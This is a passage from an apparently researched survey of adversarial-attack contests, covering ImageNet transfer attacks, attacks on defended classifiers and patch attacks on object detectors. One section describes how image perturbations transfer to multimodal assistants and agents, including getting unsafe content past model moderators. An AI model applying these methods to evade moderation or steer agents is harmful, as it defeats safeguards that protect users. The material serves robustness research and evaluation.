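DemiguiseWoo made image quality part of the attack's loss. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) contrasts PGD, which caps the size of a perturbation, with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which adds the size to the loss as a penalty. DemiguiseWoo penalised both LPIPS and squared pixel differences, and used momentum, random transformations and an ensemble of four models. It also weakened the perturbation along edges. LPIPS was one of the contest's own measures, so optimising it probably helped the team's machine score more than its standing with human judges.

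Unlike the winners, Advers dropped momentum because it found that momentum made perturbations easier to see. Instead, it transformed the image nine times at each step and averaged the nine gradients, the kind of averaging that the variance formula describes. Its perturbation budget was 32 levels. Its surrogates included Inception-v4 and an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B5, which were closely related to two stage I targets. That may explain why Advers led stage I with 95% success and fell to 80% when the targets changed.

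The fifth team, fangzheng00, stayed closest to the standard method. It added rotations of up to 30 degrees to the random transformations, applied them at every step, and ran 100 steps with a budget of 16. Four of its eight surrogates were adversarially trained.

The sixth-placed team questioned the sign function, which moves a pixel with a tiny slope as far as one with a steep slope. Zhang's *CVPR2021-Competition-Unrestricted-Adversarial-Attacks-on-ImageNet* describes replacing it with a "staircase" that takes larger steps for steeper slopes. In a simple test, this raised the score of an attack with DI and TI from about 8 to about 22 out of 100. Both scores are far below the leaders', so the standard parts alone did not guarantee a competitive entry. How teams chose surrogates and used the budget probably mattered as much.

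### What the human judges changed

In the final, five annotators compared each altered image with its original. If a majority decided that the image no longer showed the same thing, it scored zero. The annotators also rated each image's quality on a five-point scale. Any other image that fooled the target scored its average rating divided by five, so a perfect entry of 5,000 images would score 5,000.

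Chen and colleagues' description of the scale contradicts this formula. They label level 1 the best quality and level 5 the worst, so the worst-looking successful images would earn the most points. The annotators or organisers must have reversed the numbers before adding them up, since the winners treat 5 as the best possible average. The final scores are also inconsistent. In their own accounts, GoodAdv, Advers and fangzheng00 report 10,567.8, 9,081.6 and 9,026.2, five times the figures in the results table, evidently because they left out the division by five.

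A team's final score is 1,000 times its success rate times the average quality of its successful images, so the success rate can be calculated from the other two figures. AdvRandom scored 2,210 and reported an average quality of 2.85, which implies a success rate of 2210/2850, or about 77.5%. It gave 2.3 as the runner-up's average. If that figure is GoodAdv's, GoodAdv fooled the target on about 92% of images.

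The 2.3 could also belong to fangzheng00, whose figures work out at 2.30. In that case, 2.3 is the second-best quality among the leading teams, GoodAdv's average quality was at most 2.3, and GoodAdv's success rate was at least 92%. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, GoodAdv's quality was at least 2.11.

| Team | Final score | Success in the final | Average quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
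| AdvRandom | 2210 | about 77.5% (implied) | 2.85 |
| GoodAdv | 2114 | 92% or more (implied) | 2.1 to 2.3 (implied) |
| DemiguiseWoo | 1861 | ? | ? |
| Advers | 1816 | 95.48% | 1.90 |
| fangzheng00 | 1805 | 78.38% | 2.30 |

The winner, AdvRandom, therefore fooled the target on about 3,900 images and GoodAdv on about 4,600 or more, but AdvRandom's images were of better quality. Chen and colleagues attribute GoodAdv's second place to good visual quality. That explains its lead over Advers, which had a similar success rate and worse images, but GoodAdv beat fangzheng00, whose images were at least as good, because of its higher success rate.

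GoodAdv had ranked only fourth of these five on the stage II machine score, and Advers fell from second to fourth. Part of the change may reflect human taste. Advers's images had a higher machine score than fangzheng00's in stage II, but the annotators reversed that order. The teams could also change their settings between stages. Advers's success rate rose from 80% to 95%, while AdvRandom's apparently fell. Chen and colleagues do not name the final's target models, so easier targets might account for some of the rise. The contest gives a reason to distrust a machine score as a substitute for human judgment, though it wasn't a controlled experiment.

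The human ratings were also low. AdvRandom averaged 2.85, just below the middle of the scale, which the instructions describe as "so so". Images whose meaning changed counted as zeros, which lowered the average. Even the best entry's successful images were often visibly damaged.

### Was the contest unrestricted?

Chen and colleagues wanted to move beyond small, invisible noise because real attackers don't have to limit themselves to it. They cite earlier attacks that altered colours or added motion blur. Yet three of the top five teams set an explicit limit on how much any pixel could change. DemiguiseWoo set none, but its 50 small steps could change a pixel by at most 16.6 levels in total. Of the five, only GoodAdv used a different kind of change.

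The scoring rules help explain this. FID, LPIPS and the human quality rating all compare an altered image with the original, so they reward attacks that change little. Advers tried many methods in stage I and settled on pixel noise because it got a higher machine score. A marketplace buyer or moderator never sees the original, and Liu and colleagues note that defenders also have nothing to compare an uploaded picture with.

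*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) had earlier proposed a contest that avoided the comparison altogether. A model would have to tell birds from bicycles, and could abstain when unsure. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any picture, including an ordinary photograph found by trial and error, as long as human judges agreed unanimously that it showed a bird or a bicycle. One confident mistake would break a defence, and a defence would have to survive 90 days to win the main prize. To stop a model from abstaining on everything, the rules would require it to classify at least 80% of a set of clean images correctly.

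Brown and colleagues' design measures the worst case, while Alibaba's measured average performance over 5,000 fixed images. Theirs is closer to the threat the Alibaba organisers described, but it needs a task simple enough for judges to agree on. It therefore had two classes, and ImageNet's 1,000 would be a poor fit. Alibaba's version ranked attacks on models of realistic complexity, but it favoured modest changes.

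Small noise was also a sensible choice against these targets. Liu and colleagues later compared their pixel attack with one that shifts an image's colours and textures. The colour attack was slightly more effective against Swin-L, an ordinary transformer, cutting its accuracy from 99.1% to 61.8%, compared with 66.6% under the pixel attack. But the pixel attack was more effective against EfficientNet-L2, the design of one of the stage II targets, which scored 81.3% under the pixel attack and 86.0% under the colour attack.

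The result was very different against adversarially trained models. One such network classified 80.3% of clean images correctly, 78.7% under the pixel attack, and only 47.8% under the colour attack. Adversarial training against small pixel changes had given it little protection from other kinds of change. If Alibaba had used adversarially trained targets in the unrestricted contest, the teams relying on small noise would probably have struggled, and the entries might have been closer to what the organisers intended.

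### Transfer attacks on models of 2025 and 2026

Transfer attacks continued to work against commercial systems after the contest. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (2023) reports success rates of 68.7% on Tencent Cloud's image recognition and 64.8% on Baidu AI Cloud's. Liu, Chen and colleagues, including the contest organisers Dong and Zhu, found in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) that transfer kept improving as they added surrogate models. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text.

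Attackers of such multimodal models usually use CLIP networks as surrogates. These openly available networks were trained to match pictures with captions, and they represent both as comparable lists of numbers. The attacker alters a picture so that its numbers move towards those of a chosen target picture, instead of raising the loss on one class. If the attack transfers, the hidden model describes the target picture when given the altered one.

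Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, did this with three CLIP surrogates and a budget of 16/255. Their method extends the older ensemble approach by rewarding a perturbation for matching the target picture on average and penalising it when the surrogates disagree. It succeeded on 77.1% of attempts, averaged over ten commercial models, and on 83.2% against Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. For the six models also tested at smaller budgets, the average fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255. The altered pictures also got unsafe content past models acting as moderators.

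More reasoning didn't reliably help the target resist the attack. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 64% of attempts when the model answered directly and on 70% when it reasoned at length.

These rates are not directly comparable with those of 2021. The newer attacks are targeted, which is harder because an untargeted attack can disturb the model's features in any direction. But their test of success is looser. A language model compared the attacked model's description of the altered picture with its description of the picture the attack was meant to imitate, and any similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as success. A description can pass that test and still get details wrong, whereas the 2021 contest required a classification error.

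Newer models are still vulnerable. At 16 levels, Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded in 60% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two surrogates of other kinds raised these rates to 73%, 75% and 99%. But at 4 levels, every transfer attack they tried was weak against the two GPT models. The main tests used only 100 pairs of pictures, so small differences between methods mean little.

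Zhao and colleagues' method also uses momentum, but how much it helps depends on the target. Removing it cut success on GPT-6 Luna from 58% to 46% but made almost no difference on GPT-6 Astra. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) uses the momentum attack defensively. It alters the images in exercises so that AI assistants give a planned wrong answer, making it possible to catch students who rely on them. After 100 steps, all six of its surrogates gave the planned answer on 70% of the samples. The researchers developed the attack against five smaller or older GPT models.

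Some attacks still fail to transfer. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) used images optimised on three open multimodal models to try to make AI agents that operate a computer choose a particular item on the screen. On Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite, the agent chose the item 24.5% to 25.0% of the time, compared with 21.0% to 23.7% for unaltered images. On GPT-5.4-nano, it chose the item slightly less often with the altered images than with the originals. Steering a choice between items may depend more on the details of one model than changing what a picture appears to show does. If so, high success rates on image descriptions would overstate the danger to agents.

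## Attacking defended classifiers with full access and limited computing

In the 2021 Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models contest, teams submitted code for white-box attacks, and the organisers ran it on adversarially trained classifiers. The attacks had full access to these classifiers but limited computing. They did not have to transfer from surrogate models, unlike the attacks other entrants made on hidden ImageNet models that year.

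This contest and the unrestricted contest made up the series' sixth round. *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism*, a 2021 paper on a related attack, cites this contest as "CVPR2021 AIC-VI", and the unrestricted contest was also numbered VI.

### The rules

Entrants wrote their attacks for ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety), which Dong, Fu and colleagues at Tsinghua and RealAI had introduced in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020). The first version included 15 attacks and 16 defences, according to the *ARES* page on OpenI, a Chinese code-hosting site.

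| Stage | Entrants | Target models | Images per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | all teams | 13 on CIFAR-10, 2 on ImageNet | 1,000 |
| II | top 100 | 15 secret models, split the same way | the same 1,000 |
| Final | top 20 | the stage II models | 10,000 |

The secret models made it harder to tune an attack to particular targets. Seven of the fifteen models came from papers by the organisers Tianyu Pang and Yinpeng Dong, including five from one study of training methods. This weights the average towards one research group's approach to training, though it gave no team an obvious advantage.

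For an attack A, a set of models M and a set D of images x with correct labels y, the score was

Score(A) = (1/|M|) Σ_{m∈M} (1/|D|) Σ_{(x,y)∈D} 1[m(A(x)) ≠ y].

The last term is 1 if the model misclassifies the altered image and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues reported the result as a percentage. Every model counted equally, so the CIFAR-10 models made up 87% of the score. The organisers clipped any change that exceeded the budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet.

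An attack had to average fewer than 100 gradient computations and fewer than 200 forward passes per image. A forward pass computes the model's scores, and each gradient computation also counted as one forward pass. Attacking all 15 models had to take less than three hours in total on one Tesla V100 graphics processor. The baseline, PGD with 100 steps, took less than two hours.

Attacks could use only the model's final scores, not its inner layers. Before the contest, the second-placed team, UM-SIAT, had developed LAFEAT, a method that trains extra modules on a model's inner layers. The rule excluded much of this method, and the team kept only LAFEAT's loss function. The third-placed team, S3L, said the rules also excluded verification software, which can sometimes prove that no change within the allowed limit will fool a network.

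### Why the limit made effort the problem

The cap applied to the average number of steps per image, so an attack that broke one image in three steps could use the other 97 on other images. S3L tested the models with PGD and found that about 50% of images were easy to break and about 40% were almost impossible to break. The team considered the remaining 10% decisive, because they could be broken only with many steps.

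Suppose an attack spends five steps on each of 1,000 images, enough to break the easy ones and identify the hopeless ones. This uses 5,000 of its 100,000 gradients and leaves 950 steps for each of the 100 images still in doubt, compared with 100 under an even split.

S3L's percentages were rough. Breaking every image outside the hopeless 40% would have scored 60, but the best score in any stage was 52.53. Either most of the decisive images survived every attack, or more than 40% of images were hopeless. The second is more likely, because attacks with far more computing break hardly any more images.

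### Better starting points

PGD increases the loss from one starting point and can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though higher values exist elsewhere. The usual remedy is to restart from the original image plus random noise. But random pixel changes largely cancel out, so the model's scores barely change and the restarts have little variety.

Output-diversified initialisation (ODI) varies the scores instead. The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and takes a few steps of the form

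x ← Π( x + ε · sign(∇ₓ(w · f(x))) ),

where w · f(x) multiplies each class score by its weight and adds up the results. With weights of −0.6 for cat, 0.9 for dog and 0.2 for frog, the steps mainly raise the dog score and lower the cat score. PGD then takes over, and the next restart draws new weights.

The winning team, green hand, found that random weights are inefficient. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's method, A³. It records which weights led to successful attacks in the first restart. In later restarts, it favours the same sign for the weight of the correct class and uses the same sign for one randomly chosen wrong class. The remaining weights stay random.

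They tested this on 11 defences. Compared with ordinary ODI, the learned weights lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points on seven of them and 0.39 to 2.51 points on the other four. Reversing the learned signs made the attack weaker than ODI every time. On the Interpolation defence, robust accuracy was 40.01% with the learned signs, 42.52% with random ones and 55.47% with the signs reversed.

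BorderLine, in fourth place, had another objection to random weights: they may not point towards scores that a real image would produce. The team instead picked a second real image at random and changed the image under attack to make its pattern of scores resemble the second's, a method it called random real target (RRT) sampling. It used two of these steps to set the starting point, then ran 18 steps of PGD.

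### Step sizes and losses

All six leading teams shrank the step size as the attack went on. Leaving out a tiny minimum step, green hand's schedule for step i of T was

ηᵢ = ½ · η_max · (1 + cos(πi/T)).

With a maximum of 8 levels out of 255 and 30 steps, the step size starts at 8 levels, falls to 4 halfway through and is below 1 by step 24. The attack explores the allowed region with large steps, then settles on a peak with small ones. BorderLine used only two step sizes. Its first five steps were 2ε, enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range, and the next 13 were ε/4. It added momentum (MI) only in the second phase, because the early directions were too unreliable to accumulate.

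UM-SIAT changed the loss by dividing every score by the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Suppose a model gives its three classes scores of 40, 10 and 5, and the first is correct. The usual loss is about 10⁻¹³, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, so the part of the gradient that would lower that class's score is zero. Dividing by the gap of 30 changes the scores to 1.33, 0.33 and 0.17. The loss rises to 0.52, and the attack has a usable gradient.

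The fifth-placed team, Kanra, changed how its attack used the margin loss, which is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) had described a subtler cause of overestimated robustness than gradient masking, in which one of these two terms can dominate the gradient and push the attack in the wrong direction. Kanra therefore used only one term for the first half of each restart, alternating between raising the highest wrong score and lowering the correct one, then used the full margin for the second half.

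Targeting a particular wrong class can also help. BorderLine chose a new target class at each restart, starting with the wrong class the model ranked most likely. UM-SIAT first ran a ten-step test. If targeted attacks run after untargeted ones sharply lowered a model's accuracy, the team treated the model as weak and divided the remaining steps among nine target classes. On stronger models, it used all the remaining steps on the untargeted loss. BalaBala2020, in sixth place, found that most images that fooled the model ended up in one of the two most likely wrong classes, so it targeted both at once.

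### Which images to abandon

Once an attack succeeds on an image, further work on that image doesn't raise the score. UM-SIAT, Kanra and BalaBala2020 all describe stopping at that point and using the saved steps on images where the attack hasn't yet succeeded. Deciding when to give up on one of those images is harder, since a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

S3L first attacked each image for five steps with a larger budget, such as 2ε. If that attack failed, the team dropped the image, because any adversarial example within ε is also within 2ε, so an attack at the smaller budget would probably fail too. If the larger attack succeeded, S3L shrank the change to ε and checked whether it still worked. The team estimated that this test wrongly dropped about one image in 10,000.

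Green hand ranked the images by loss and dropped those with the lowest. In the published version of the method, the first restart drops no images. The share dropped then rises by 10 percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, and more slowly from there to 97%. Liu, Cheng and colleagues justified this by running 2,000-step attacks on five models. As the attacks went on, the images on which they would eventually succeed were increasingly concentrated among those with the highest losses.

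The team's contest entry used 17 restarts, and the number of steps per restart rose from 10 to 60. If it rose evenly, an image that was attacked in every restart received about 600 steps, six times the permitted average.

BalaBala2020 gave more steps to the images that were hardest to attack. It also combined changes that had worked on other images into one general perturbation and began each restart by trying it, a step that required no gradients. It placed sixth, but its score was almost the same as those of the teams above it, so the ranking doesn't show that spending more steps on hard images was a mistake.

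### What each part added

BorderLine's stage I scores show how much the pieces contributed.

| Attack | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 | |
| with ODI | 51.76 | 5.58 |
| with multiple targets as well | 52.09 | 0.33 |
| with momentum as well | 52.23 | 0.14 |
| with RRT in place of ODI | 52.40 | 0.17 |

Plain PGD would have put the average robust accuracy of these models at 53.8%, overstating it by about six percentage points compared with the 47.6% found by BorderLine's full attack. Diversified starts account for nine-tenths of the difference. The last two gains amount to about 21 and 26 more wrong answers out of 15,000, so another run might change them. The gains also depend on the order in which the team added the parts.

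Individual models probably differ widely from the six-point average. Liu, Cheng and colleagues' tests included five of the stage I defences, with the same network design. Compared with A³, PGD overstated the robustness of four of them by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. On the fifth, Feature Scatter, PGD left 54.63% of images correctly classified and A³ left 36.31%, a difference of 18 points.

Those five gaps add up to about 22 points, but BorderLine's average implies a total of 93 across 15 models. Some of the other ten must also have had large gaps, unless BorderLine's plain PGD was much weaker than the paper's version, which used the margin loss and four restarts. In either case, a researcher who relied on plain PGD could have overestimated the defences' robustness and ranked them wrongly.

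### Twenty-two images in 10,000

| Place | Team | Final score | Stage II score | Stage I score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green hand | 51.104 | 50.93 | 52.53 |
| 2 | UM-SIAT | 50.961 | 50.65 | 52.39 |
| 3 | S3L | 50.955 | 50.56 | 52.13 |
| 4 | BorderLine | 50.895 | 50.69 | 52.40 |
| 5 | Kanra | 50.888 | 50.65 | 52.18 |
| 6 | BalaBala2020 | 50.887 | 50.55 | 51.89 |

First and sixth place were 0.217 points apart, or about 22 images in 10,000 on an average model. Green hand led UM-SIAT by 14 images, and the five teams behind Green hand were within about 7 images of each other. Kanra beat BalaBala2020 by one or two wrong answers out of 150,000.

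Random restarts make the results vary a little from run to run, so the lower-placed teams could easily have finished in a different order. S3L was fifth of these six in both earlier stages and third in the final. Green hand's lead is more convincing because it came first in all three stages.

The close scores could mean that the teams had found nearly every image that can be broken, or that they had all missed the same ones because their methods were similar. Every team built on PGD with shrinking steps, and five of the six used ODI or a close variant. If some images can only be broken in another way, all six scores would be too low by a similar amount.

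AutoAttack offers a partial check because it combines different kinds of attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes its four parts. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that, like UM-SIAT's, does not change if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. Each part attacks only the images on which the earlier ones failed.

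AutoAttack would have exceeded the contest's computing limits. On one large CIFAR-10 model, Liu, Cheng and colleagues counted 51.2 million forward passes and 12.9 million gradient computations for the 10,000 test images, or 5,120 and 1,290 per image. Those are about 26 and 13 times what an entrant could use. A³ needed 449 forward passes and 220 gradient computations per image, which is also over the limits, so the team must have entered a version that used less computation.

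A³ gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 defences, but by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns that unequal computing budgets can bias comparisons between attacks. AutoAttack had the larger budget here, so the inequality doesn't explain A³'s small lead.

Other attacks have produced similar results. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) tested a small CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and measured robust accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack and 50.44% under a separate suite based on relaxing the constraint. FAB and Square broke no images that the PGD variants had missed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left FAB out of its tests because the attack was too weak to matter.

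The contest scores were therefore probably fairly accurate measures of robustness for ordinary adversarially trained models. This can't be proved without a lower bound on robustness, and the evidence is weaker for defences that hide their gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of several defences that were almost completely broken by attacks designed for them. Agreement between general-purpose attacks is therefore poor evidence of an unusual defence's robustness.

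### RobustBench and the current figures

RobustBench has become the usual place to compare defended classifiers. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submitted model, flag results that look unreliable, and accept lower robustness figures from outside researchers. They noted that the 2017 and 2018 contests could capture only the best defences available at their deadlines. The Alibaba contest had the same limitation, which RobustBench avoids by having no closing date.

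They also criticised the first ARES benchmark for evaluating only three CIFAR-10 defences against the kind of pixel budget used here, and for leaving out some of the strongest defences and attacks. In a few cases, its results showed more robustness than the original papers had reported. The 30 models and stronger attacks of the 2021 contest partly addressed these problems.

Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if another general-purpose attack consistently beat it using similar computing power. A³ seems to meet that standard, judging by its own paper, but in 2026 Bunzel still described AutoAttack as RobustBench's method. A gain of 0.1 points may not have justified making old and new results harder to compare.

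The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 66.56% in spring 2021, and the current record is 75.28%. The averages in Bunzel's survey are much lower, at 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models and 46.69% for the 30 ImageNet models. None of the CIFAR-10 models is from after 2024, so the current record is more than two years old. The best models still fail on roughly a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and more than a third of ImageNet images.

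The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet records both come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies existing models without retraining them. Each feature inside a network has an average value over the training images. MeanSparse replaces values close to that average with the average itself and leaves the others alone, so an attacker's small change to a value near the average has no effect. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%.

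The operator's gradient is zero in the blocked range, and Amini and colleagues give this as a reason not to train with the operator in place. Zero gradients can also hinder an attacker, so some of the gain might come from gradient masking. AutoAttack includes Square, an attack that uses no gradients, which partly guards against mistaking masking for robustness.

### What became of ARES

Tsinghua and Alibaba researchers followed the contest's online benchmark with a larger one, ARES-Bench, at the same web address. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used it to evaluate 55 ImageNet models. Their co-authors included Yuefeng Chen, Yuan He and Hui Xue, three of Alibaba's contest organisers.

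The organisers had wanted stronger ways to measure robustness. When they measured it themselves in the new study two years later, they used the internationally standard white-box attacks FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, and none of the contest's winning attacks.

For each image, ARES-Bench searches for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds, then plots the model's accuracy against the budget. Unlike a single score, the curve shows whether one model is more robust than another at every budget or only at some. Two earlier studies had disagreed over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the different budgets the studies used.

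The study also measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on unaltered images. For ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 78.1% on ordinary ImageNet images and from 41.3% to 14.1% on a collection of unusually difficult photographs, but rose from 53.5% to 59.4% on drawings and other renditions. Marketplaces receive many odd photographs from honest sellers, so for them the loss on difficult pictures could outweigh the protection.

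The trained models may have been more useful to other researchers than the attacks. The best was Swin-L, a transformer with over 60% robust accuracy at 4/255. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used it and three other ARES models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They noted that three more models, all high on RobustBench, the main international leaderboard, were built on ARES's Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L. The leaderboard's most robust ImageNet model is probably one of these, which would mean it was built on a model from the partnership that ran the contest.

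Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because when two models give opposite answers to a two-way question, each person must agree with exactly one of them. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small pixel changes evidently doesn't make a model classify images as people do.

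*ARES 2.0*, from the Tsinghua group thu-ml, moved the library to PyTorch and added object detection and adversarial training. In March 2025, the open-source tracker ecosyste.ms listed the library's last update as October 2023.

### The defences left out

The organisers accepted only adversarially trained models, partly because these were the strongest defences available. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so using such models as targets would have made it hard to tell good attacks apart.

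They also wanted models that made no random choices and had usable gradients. RobustBench has similar rules and also excludes defences that solve an optimisation problem for every image. Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded features often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust. An attacker can usually get around them, for example by averaging gradients over many random draws or by replacing a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation. But the right workaround depends on the defence, so no single program can test them all fairly.

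The exclusions made the scores more reliable, but the contest covered fewer defences as a result. Some defences use randomness to prove robustness, not just to hide weaknesses. A filter in real use may also compress or resize an image before classifying it, and compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient. A company can't use the contest's scores to judge how much protection such steps add.

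Randomness alone probably adds little protection. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that it can make a model more vulnerable to someone who keeps trying, and that defences often work as well without it. Suppose a randomised filter wrongly accepts a given altered photograph 10% of the time. A test that submits the picture once will usually record a successful defence, but a seller who can upload it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through.

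## Hiding objects from detectors with small patches

In 2020, the year before the contests on ImageNet and defended classifiers, Alibaba and Tsinghua asked entrants to hide objects from object detectors, which locate and label each object in a picture. This was round 4 of the series, the Alibaba-Tsinghua Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection, and it was part of the AnalytiCup, a set of contests at the CIKM conference. Entrants used adversarial patches, which are small regions of an image that the attacker may change freely. Researchers often study patches because someone can stick one on a real object but can't alter everything a camera sees.

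### How a detector decides

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer for a whole image, a detector assigns a confidence to each of thousands of candidate boxes and drops those below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest confidence and discards any that overlap it heavily.

The discarded boxes make the attacker's job harder. Suppose three overlapping boxes surround a horse, with confidences of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.64, and the threshold is 0.5. The detector reports only the first. If an attack lowers that box's confidence to 0.40, the detector reports the 0.81 box instead. The attack hides the horse only if it lowers all three confidences below 0.5.

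Entrants could inspect two of the four target detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. YOLOv4 works in one stage, giving each box a confidence that it contains an object, and its threshold in the contest was 0.5. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions that might contain objects and then assigning each to an object class or to "background". It reports a region if the top class is an object class with a score above 0.3. According to Bao's *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*, Faster R-CNN proposes more than 100,000 regions, over ten times as many as YOLOv4.

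Faster R-CNN was harder to fool than YOLOv4. The second-placed team hid every object from YOLOv4 in 98.3% of images, but from Faster R-CNN in only 76.5% (Wu, Dai and Xia, 2020). Their paper, *DPAttack*, attributes the difference to Faster R-CNN's design: each feature covers a smaller area of the image, and the detector gives all the features in a region equal weight, so a local disturbance has less influence. *Fooling Object Detectors*, by the 17th-placed team of Zhang, Wang and Ruan, instead attributes it to Faster R-CNN's threshold of 0.3, which forces an attacker to lower every box's score further. The contest results can't separate these explanations because the two detectors differed in both design and threshold.

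### The score

The contest used 1,000 photographs from COCO, resized to 500 × 500 pixels. They showed 20 kinds of object, according to the organisers' description, which FenHua reproduces. In each image, a team could change up to 2% of the pixels, or 5,000, in at most ten patches. The rules did not limit how much each pixel could change.

For an original image x, an altered image x* and a detector m, the score was

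S(x, x*, m) = (2 − R/5000) × (1 − min(B(x), B(x*)) / B(x)).

R is the number of changed pixels, and B is the number of boxes the detector reports. The first factor falls from 2 to 1 as a team uses up its pixel allowance. The second is the share of boxes that disappear, and the minimum keeps it from going below zero if an attack creates extra boxes. The formula depends only on the number of boxes, so a new false box cancels out a hidden real one.

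Suppose a detector finds four boxes in an image, and a team hides three of them by changing 1,500 pixels. The score is (2 − 0.3) × (1 − 1/4), or 1.275. If the team can hide the last box by changing another 500 pixels, the score rises to 1.6. Hiding the last box raises the score as long as it takes fewer than 2,125 extra pixels. Once every box is hidden, the team can raise its score only by changing fewer pixels.

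The final score was the sum over all images and all four detectors, so the maximum was just under 8,000. An attack that hid every object from all four detectors but used its full allowance would have scored 4,000.

### How patches became lines

Zhang and colleagues describe a patch under these rules as any group of changed pixels that touch, even at their corners, so its shape didn't matter. A grid of three horizontal and three vertical lines, each 100 pixels long and one pixel wide, contains 591 pixels and counts as one patch. A solid square spanning the same area would contain 10,000 pixels, twice the allowance. If the grid hides every object, it scores 1.88.

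After reviewing other leading entries, Zhang and colleagues concluded that thin lines disturbed a detector more than blocks did and used fewer pixels. They suggest that a block affects only a small part of the output of a convolutional network's filters, while a line crosses a wider area.

Wu and colleagues put star-shaped and grid-shaped patches at the centre of each detected box. Their loss included only class scores still above the threshold, so the attack stopped optimising against boxes that had already disappeared. The table gives their results on Faster R-CNN, where the maximum score was just under 2,000.

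| Patch shape | Pixels changed | Images with every object hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1 line each way | 0.55% | 15.3% | 906 |
| Star, 0.8 times the box size | 1.05% | 65.4% | 1,241 |
| Grid, 2 lines each way | 1.10% | 61.5% | 1,160 |
| Star, full box size | 1.27% | 78.8% | 1,203 |
| Grid, 3 lines each way | 1.47% | 86.5% | 1,076 |
| Grid, 4 lines each way | 1.63% | 84.6% | 1,017 |
| Best of these for each image | 0.98% | 76.5% | 1,436 |

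The three-line grid hid every object in the most images, but it scored lower than the smaller star, which failed on about a third of the images. A team trying to maximize its score would therefore choose the less reliable attack. The success rates for single shapes all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 52, so Wu and colleagues may have tested those shapes on only 52 images. Small differences between the success rates could be due to chance.

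The champions, Liu, Zhu and Huang (2020), in *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection*, let the gradient choose the pixels. Their team had the same name, green hand, as the winners of the 2021 contest on defended classifiers, and may have had a member in common. They had noticed that an attack affects some objects early and others late, so pixels chosen at the start would mostly target the objects that respond first. Their method, EWR-PGD, therefore chose pixels repeatedly:

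1. Compute the gradient of the loss on both known detectors, and select the k pixels with the largest values.
2. Join each selected pixel to its nearest selected neighbour with a line, until the number of patches is within the limit.
3. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, then start again from the altered image. Stop after about ten rounds, or when the score no longer improves.

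These restarts continued from the previous result, unlike those in the classifier attacks. The loss gave most weight to boxes just under the threshold. For YOLOv4, the weight was 10 for confidences between 0.4 and 0.5, 1 between 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.01 below 0.2. The published formula stops at 0.5, but the attack must hide boxes above 0.5, so the top weight presumably applied to them too.

EWR-PGD scored over 2,500 when it used only YOLOv4 to make the changes, over 2,600 with only Faster R-CNN, and over 3,560 with both. Adjusting k and the permitted length of the lines for each image raised the score to 3,761. Liu and colleagues did not test the method without restarts or without lines, so their results don't show how much either contributed.

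Bao, who came fourth, used crosses centred on each box. He or she considered square patches easy to make physically but wasteful of pixels.

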